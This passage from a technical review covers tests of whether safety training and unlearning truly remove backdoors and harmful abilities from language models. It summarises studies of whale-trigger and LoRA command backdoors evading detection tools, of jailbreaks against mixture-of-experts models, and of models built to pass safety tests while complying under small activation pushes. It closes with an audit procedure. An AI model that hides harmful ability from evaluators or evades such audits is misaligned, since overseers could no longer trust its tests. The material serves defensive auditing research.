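Petrowitsch and colleagues tested activation differences, Diff Mining and weight comparisons on five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One model mentioned whales whenever a secret trigger appeared. The activation difference ranked a whale-related word 131st among about 72,600 words, and Diff Mining ranked one first. After training that suppressed the backdoor's trace on ordinary text, the ranks fell to 13,983 and 8,582, although the backdoor remained. The best weight comparison ranked a whale-related word first both before and after this training. However, reordering an MLP's neurons can hide the effects of fine-tuning from weight comparisons without changing the model's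 outputs, and none of the tools withstood both kinds of evasion.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores a tool that describes activation differences in plain language. The tool is trained on the original model's activations, so the paper also examines whether it can reconstruct those of fine-tuned versions. If it can't, it could misread a rotated feature, as a frozen probe does.

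The table shows which shortcuts each test can reveal. It leaves out control runs and control tasks, which check the other tests but don't reveal shortcuts themselves.

| Test | Norm inflation | Translation | Rotation | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Yes | If the added vector is long | No | No |
| Angles to the original activations | Not if growth is uniform | Usually | Yes | Only at measured layers and positions |
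| Distance to the original activations | Yes | Yes | Yes, but small if the feature is weak | Only at measured layers and positions |
| Old probe with a new cut-off | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| New probe at the same layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New probes at all layers and positions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the classifier can read the new form |
| CKA on all texts | Not if growth is uniform | Not if all texts move together | Not if relations between texts stay the same | Only at measured layers and positions |
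| Scan, separation only | No | No | No | No |
| Scan, comparison with the original | If growth is uneven | If only some texts move | Yes, if large enough | No |
| Mean difference on unrelated text | If it affects such text | If it affects such text | If the mean turns too | No |

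## Tests that intervene on the model

Researchers test whether a model still uses what its activations contain by changing something inside it and observing what it writes. The simplest such change is ablation, which recovered much of the knowledge that RMU and LUNAR had masked. Researchers also restore part of the original model's processing, push its activations towards harmful answers, or train it a little further. If harmful behaviour returns after a change too small to have taught it, the model probably kept the ability. If the behaviour doesn't return, the ability may be gone, or the researchers may have changed the wrong thing.

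### Restoring the original routing

Relocation can occur even when the training loss doesn't involve activations. Liang, Wang and colleagues found it in mixture-of-experts models (*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, 2026). Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. OLMoE, the model they studied most closely, has 16 layers of 64 experts and sends each token to eight in each layer.

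They fine-tuned all of its weights to refuse jailbreak prompts, with an ordinary loss on the text of the refusals. Such training can correct the experts that help to produce harmful answers, or it can teach the router to avoid them. To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original model used while reading each jailbreak prompt. They then forced the fine-tuned model to use the same experts while reading, and let it write its answer normally. The table gives the share of harmless answers:

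| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With the old routing, the fully fine-tuned model's harmlessness fell by between 0.38 and 0.46, or between half and three quarters of the gain from training. The rest of the gain remained, so full fine-tuning had also repaired some experts.

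RASA, the paper's own method, lost only 0.04 to 0.06. It finds the experts that successful jailbreaks activate more often than refused versions of the same requests, and trains only those experts with the router frozen. It then trains the router to route jailbreaks the way it routes the refused versions.

The comparison somewhat favours RASA, because full fine-tuning had changed the routing five to nine times as much, so restoring it disturbed the model more. Randomly changing the routing by the same amount would show how much the disturbance matters by itself. My guess is that a merely disturbed model would write gibberish more often than usable harmful answers.

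Liang and colleagues also restored the original weights of the experts that RASA had selected, 10 to 15 percent of each layer, which lowered harmlessness from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 0.92, but this control is weaker than it looks, because RASA never changes most experts and restoring an unchanged one does nothing. They got more convincing evidence by copying the repaired experts into the original model, which raised its harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74.

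### Pushing activations, with a random push for comparison

A model can pass ordinary safety tests while a small push on its activations is enough to make it comply. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built such models on purpose from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful answers. At one middle layer, they subtracted the original's mean activation at the last token of harmful prompts from the copy's.
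2. They scaled this difference to 6 percent of the typical activation norm.
3. They trained the original to refuse harmful requests as usual but to comply when this vector was present at every position. A KL anchor kept its ordinary outputs close to the original's, and another term pulled its middle-layer activations towards those of the harmful copy.

The resulting "dissociated" models refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals. A probe fitted to the original model worked equally well on both, with an AUROC of about 1.0. However, the probe used the average activation over the answer, while the models differed most visibly at the last token of the prompt, so a probe at that position might have detected the difference.

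The interventions did separate the models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests fulfilled, for the original and then the dissociated model:

| Intervention | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 13 → 5 |
| Targeted push | 3 → 54 | 9 → 86 | 48 → 82 |
| Push along the harmful direction | 0 → 96 | 8 → 83 | 17 → 88 |
| Model's activations copied into the original | 0 → 17 | 2 → 55 | 13 → 43 |

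The targeted push used a 16-step search for vectors that would make the model begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is how to". These vectors had the same length limit as the trained vector, but the search did not use the trained vector's direction. Its success is therefore better evidence than the success of the push that the models had learned to respond to.

Random pushes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12 percent of the time. Without this control, the result could simply mean that any disturbance breaks the model. The original model is also a necessary control, because a good search can defeat ordinary refusal training. It did so on 48 percent of requests to the original Qwen.

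A random push is a weak control, though, because it is nearly perpendicular to the harmful direction. In 2,500 dimensions, a random push of length 6 typically moves the activation only about 6/√2,500, or 0.12, along that direction. Pushing along another meaningful direction, such as one for language or sentiment, would be a stronger control.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples supported the same conclusion. The dissociated models fulfilled 80 percent of harmful requests by step 5, the earliest measurement, while the originals needed 10 to 25 steps. This also held for harmful examples from a dataset that was not used to build the models.

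Jiang and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. They ran the same audit on five released models, one of them deliberately uncensored. Of the other four, only Qwen2.5-7B stood out, complying with 16 of 60 requests under a 6 percent push along the harmful direction and with 8 when the push was in a random direction. The circuit-broken Llama-3 did not respond to any of the interventions, but Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack had succeeded against it every time, so resisting small pushes at a few layers does not show that a model will resist other attacks.

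Norm inflation weakens the effect of adding a fixed-length vector to the activations, as it does with the perturbations in latent adversarial training. Testers should therefore set the vector's length based on the trained model's own activations on the same prompts.

### Deleting a backdoor in only some layers

Deleting a direction in too few layers can strengthen the behaviour the deletion was meant to suppress. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, which people often download from strangers. They trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B that made the model print a malicious command when a certain phrase followed the request.

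A LoRA adapter adds BAx to a module's output, where x is the input and A and B are small matrices. Fu and Gao compared each module's adapter output with and without trigger phrases and found the main direction u of the difference. They then replaced B with

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

This is directional ablation applied to weights, and it stops the adapter from writing along u. Applying it to all layers lowered the backdoor's success rate from 60.4 percent to zero. Applying it only to layers 0 to 7 raised the rate to 70.8 percent, and applying it only to layers 8 to 15 raised it to 66.7 percent. The rate at which the model printed the command without any trigger also rose, from 8.3 to 66.7 percent. Fu and Gao suggest that the partial deletion disrupted ordinary instruction following, so the model defaulted to the memorised command.

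The ten-point rise could be partly chance, since the 240 test prompts combined only 12 requests with 20 endings. Chance is a less likely explanation for the false alarms. A tester who tried only the early layers might have concluded that the deleted direction was suppressing the backdoor. Repeating the deletion in different groups of layers, and checking ordinary prompts each time, guards against this mistake.

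Even the complete deletion did not remove the backdoor. After one pass through five poisoned examples, its success rate returned to 100 percent, while a clean model given the same training stayed at zero. After a second pass, the clean model also reached 100 percent, so the timing of the measurement matters.

Deleting six directions from both A and B kept the rate at zero after the first pass, as in the clean model. This is roughly the result expected if the backdoor had been removed, since the model should then relearn it no faster than a clean model learns it.

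When a model relearns a backdoor more slowly than a clean model learns it, the cause can be resistance to the new training, so the slowness is weak evidence about what the model contained before. An adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples reached only 41.7 percent after two passes, although it had never contained the backdoor. Randomly rotating its output directions, with every length unchanged, brought the figure back to 100 percent. The harmless training had evidently pushed in directions that opposed the backdoor.

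### Training on some facts and testing on others

Fu and Gao had a clean model for comparison because the backdoor came from an adapter. It is harder to test whether knowledge from pretraining has been removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that the ideal comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, but that this is too expensive for modern language models.

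Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning method. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. In other words, examining the unlearned weights would not help anyone guess the answer.

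Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by splitting the facts the model was meant to forget into five groups. They train the unlearned model on four groups, 628 questions in all, and test it on the remaining 157. The facts have to be independent. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help with the year Pac-Man came out. If training on the four groups brings back facts in the fifth, the model must still have held those facts.

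The tests covered RMU, training on wrong answers, and a method that lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten while preserving other text. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88 percent for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent.

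The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attack's success because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60 percent on four-option questions and the unlearned model scores 52.8 percent after the attack. The recovery rate is 88 percent, but subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing from both scores lowers it to 27.8/35, or 79 percent. A model that had lost every fact would still have a recovery rate of 42 percent from guessing.

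Deeb and Roger used invented people with random birth years to check that the training wasn't teaching the answers. A model with no earlier training on these people scored at most 31.2 percent after the same training, not far above guessing.

They also built a model that had to still contain the facts after unlearning. They taught it birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 32 percent, and training on some of those years raised accuracy on the others to 92 percent. A failed recovery still wouldn't prove that the facts were gone, because they could be stored in separate places, in which case recovering one wouldn't recover the rest.

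#### Relearning from harmless text

Fine-tuning may restore an unlearned model's answers even when the training text contains none of the forgotten facts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on general information from public articles, after checking that it did not answer the test questions. GPT-4 then rated the relevance of the models' answers to hazardous questions. The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 out of 10. Its score fell to 1.67 after one kind of unlearning and rose back to 5.2 after the fine-tuning. Because the ratings measured relevance, part of the recovery may be a return to fluent writing.

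A smaller experiment shows how retraining on related text can restore unlearned text. Hu and colleagues made a model memorise lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists. When they retrained it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony", the model produced "Mark" again, because unlearning had made both names less likely without removing the association between them. The recovery rate was 100 percent with seven repetitions of the pair in the original lists and zero with one.

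Training on gibberish also brought the pair back 9 percent of the time, and training on a list of women's names did so 20 percent of the time, so a relearning test needs a comparison run on unrelated text. That text should probably match the relearning text in form, because *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that shared sentence structure explains more of the recovery than shared subject matter.

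### What the extra training may teach

A test that trains the model can supply the knowledge it is supposed to detect. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU questions about fictitious authors existed. Training the model on questions about some of these authors significantly improved its answers about others. It had no earlier knowledge of them to recover, so the questions must share patterns that help with guessing.

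Feng and colleagues extend the objection to optimised prompts. An earlier attack used a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000. Such a string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or roughly 1,500 bits. Answering 55 percent of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers. But the attackers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it isn't obvious where the other answers would have come from.

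Their experiment is more persuasive than this calculation. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a string on that model using seven of the questions. The same string raised the ordinary Llama's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The string may have carried information about the answers or just made the model better at multiple-choice questions. Either way, a higher score under an optimised prompt is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

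The results also depend on the format of the answer. With an optimised string, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9 percent of biosecurity questions but got only 26.3 percent right when it had to write the answer. Hu and colleagues similarly found that relearning after RMU restored multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions.

The objection does not apply to every recovery. Feng and colleagues themselves describe an experiment where training on five examples from outside the forgotten material raised an RMU model's biosecurity score from 29.9 to 62.4 percent, close to its 64.4 percent before unlearning. Five such examples can't teach a model hundreds of answers about biology. The objection is most serious for long training on closely related questions, and Deeb and Roger answer it for only one of their datasets, which uses invented birthdays.

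Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and report how much information an attack can add, and that they test several answer formats. Running the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge would directly measure how much information the attack adds.

### When the explanation fits any network

Learned interventions have a similar weakness, because with enough freedom they can make almost any account of a model appear correct. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this for a common way of testing such accounts. The tester proposes an algorithm, such as "decide whether the request is harmful, then refuse if it is", and trains a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. The tester then takes a harmless request, replaces the value of its "harmful" variable with the value from a harmful request, maps the result back to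 an activation and checks whether the model refuses.

Suppose every input produces a different activation, and each possible output can be produced by some activation at that layer. An unrestricted map can then identify the input from its activation, look up what the algorithm should do and write an activation that produces the expected answer, whatever the network was computing. The full theorem also assumes a countable set of inputs, a network large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and correct outputs in normal use.

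This happened in practice with untrained language models with random weights. The models could not identify which of two people in a sentence receives an object, yet flexible maps made them match an algorithm for the task with 100 percent accuracy on held-out examples. Linear maps came close to matching it perfectly only in a fully trained model. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem but requires assuming that the model stores the feature linearly, and the LEACE experiments showed that information can survive in nonlinear forms.

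Safety auditors face the same choice between simple and flexible interventions. Deleting one direction may miss knowledge that the model stores in a more complicated way. A flexible repair trained to bring harmful answers back may produce those answers itself, which auditors can check for by applying the same repair to a model that lacks the ability.

### Auditing one trained model

The following procedure starts with tests that only run the model and ends with tests that retrain it. The auditor needs the original model, a control trained without the safety term and, for the later steps, a model that never had the knowledge or behaviour. If no such model exists, the auditor can use invented facts instead. A clear recovery at any step shows that the training did not remove everything, and the remaining steps then mainly help measure how much survived.

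1. Request the unwanted behaviour in several formats, including open questions and prompts that supply the opening of the answer. If the model complies, the training has failed at its most basic aim. If it doesn't, the knowledge may still be there.

2. Compare its activations with those of the original and the control, and refit the probes. A longer or shifted activation on harmful text gives the auditor a vector to delete in the next step. A readable feature shows that information remains, but not that the model uses it. If no probe can read the feature, that is only weak evidence of removal, since probes also failed on RMU models that still had the knowledge.

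3. Undo the suspected change by deleting the added direction or restoring the old routing, in one group of layers at a time and then in all of them. Repeat this with random changes of the same size, and check harmless prompts. Correct answers that return only after the targeted change show that training had masked the knowledge. Fluent but wrong answers are inconclusive. If nothing returns, the knowledge may be gone or the masking may involve more than the auditor undid. Copying the original's weights or activations back is a poor test here, because they can bring the missing knowledge with them.

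4. Search for small pushes that restore the behaviour, at several layers and with lengths set from the model's current norms. Run the same search on a model with ordinary refusal training, and try random pushes of equal length. If the audited model gives way much more easily than the comparison model, and random pushes fail, harmful behaviour is still within easy reach. If random pushes work too, the model is fragile in general. If every push fails, the result covers only the layers and lengths tried.

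5. Fine-tune the model briefly, first on harmless text and then on some of the forgotten facts, and test it on separate facts every few steps. Give the comparison model the same training. Faster recovery than in the comparison model means that the audited model had kept something useful. Equal speed is good evidence of removal. Slower recovery may mean only that the model resists this kind of training.

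6. Repeat the fine-tuning with different learning rates, longer runs and attacks designed for the particular safety method. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates for each method. A late recovery is hard to interpret, because by then the comparison model may have learned the material too. If the audited model still recovers no faster than the comparison model, the auditor can report that the known attacks found nothing left to recover at the cost tested. Knowledge that the model hides separately for each fact could still escape all six steps.
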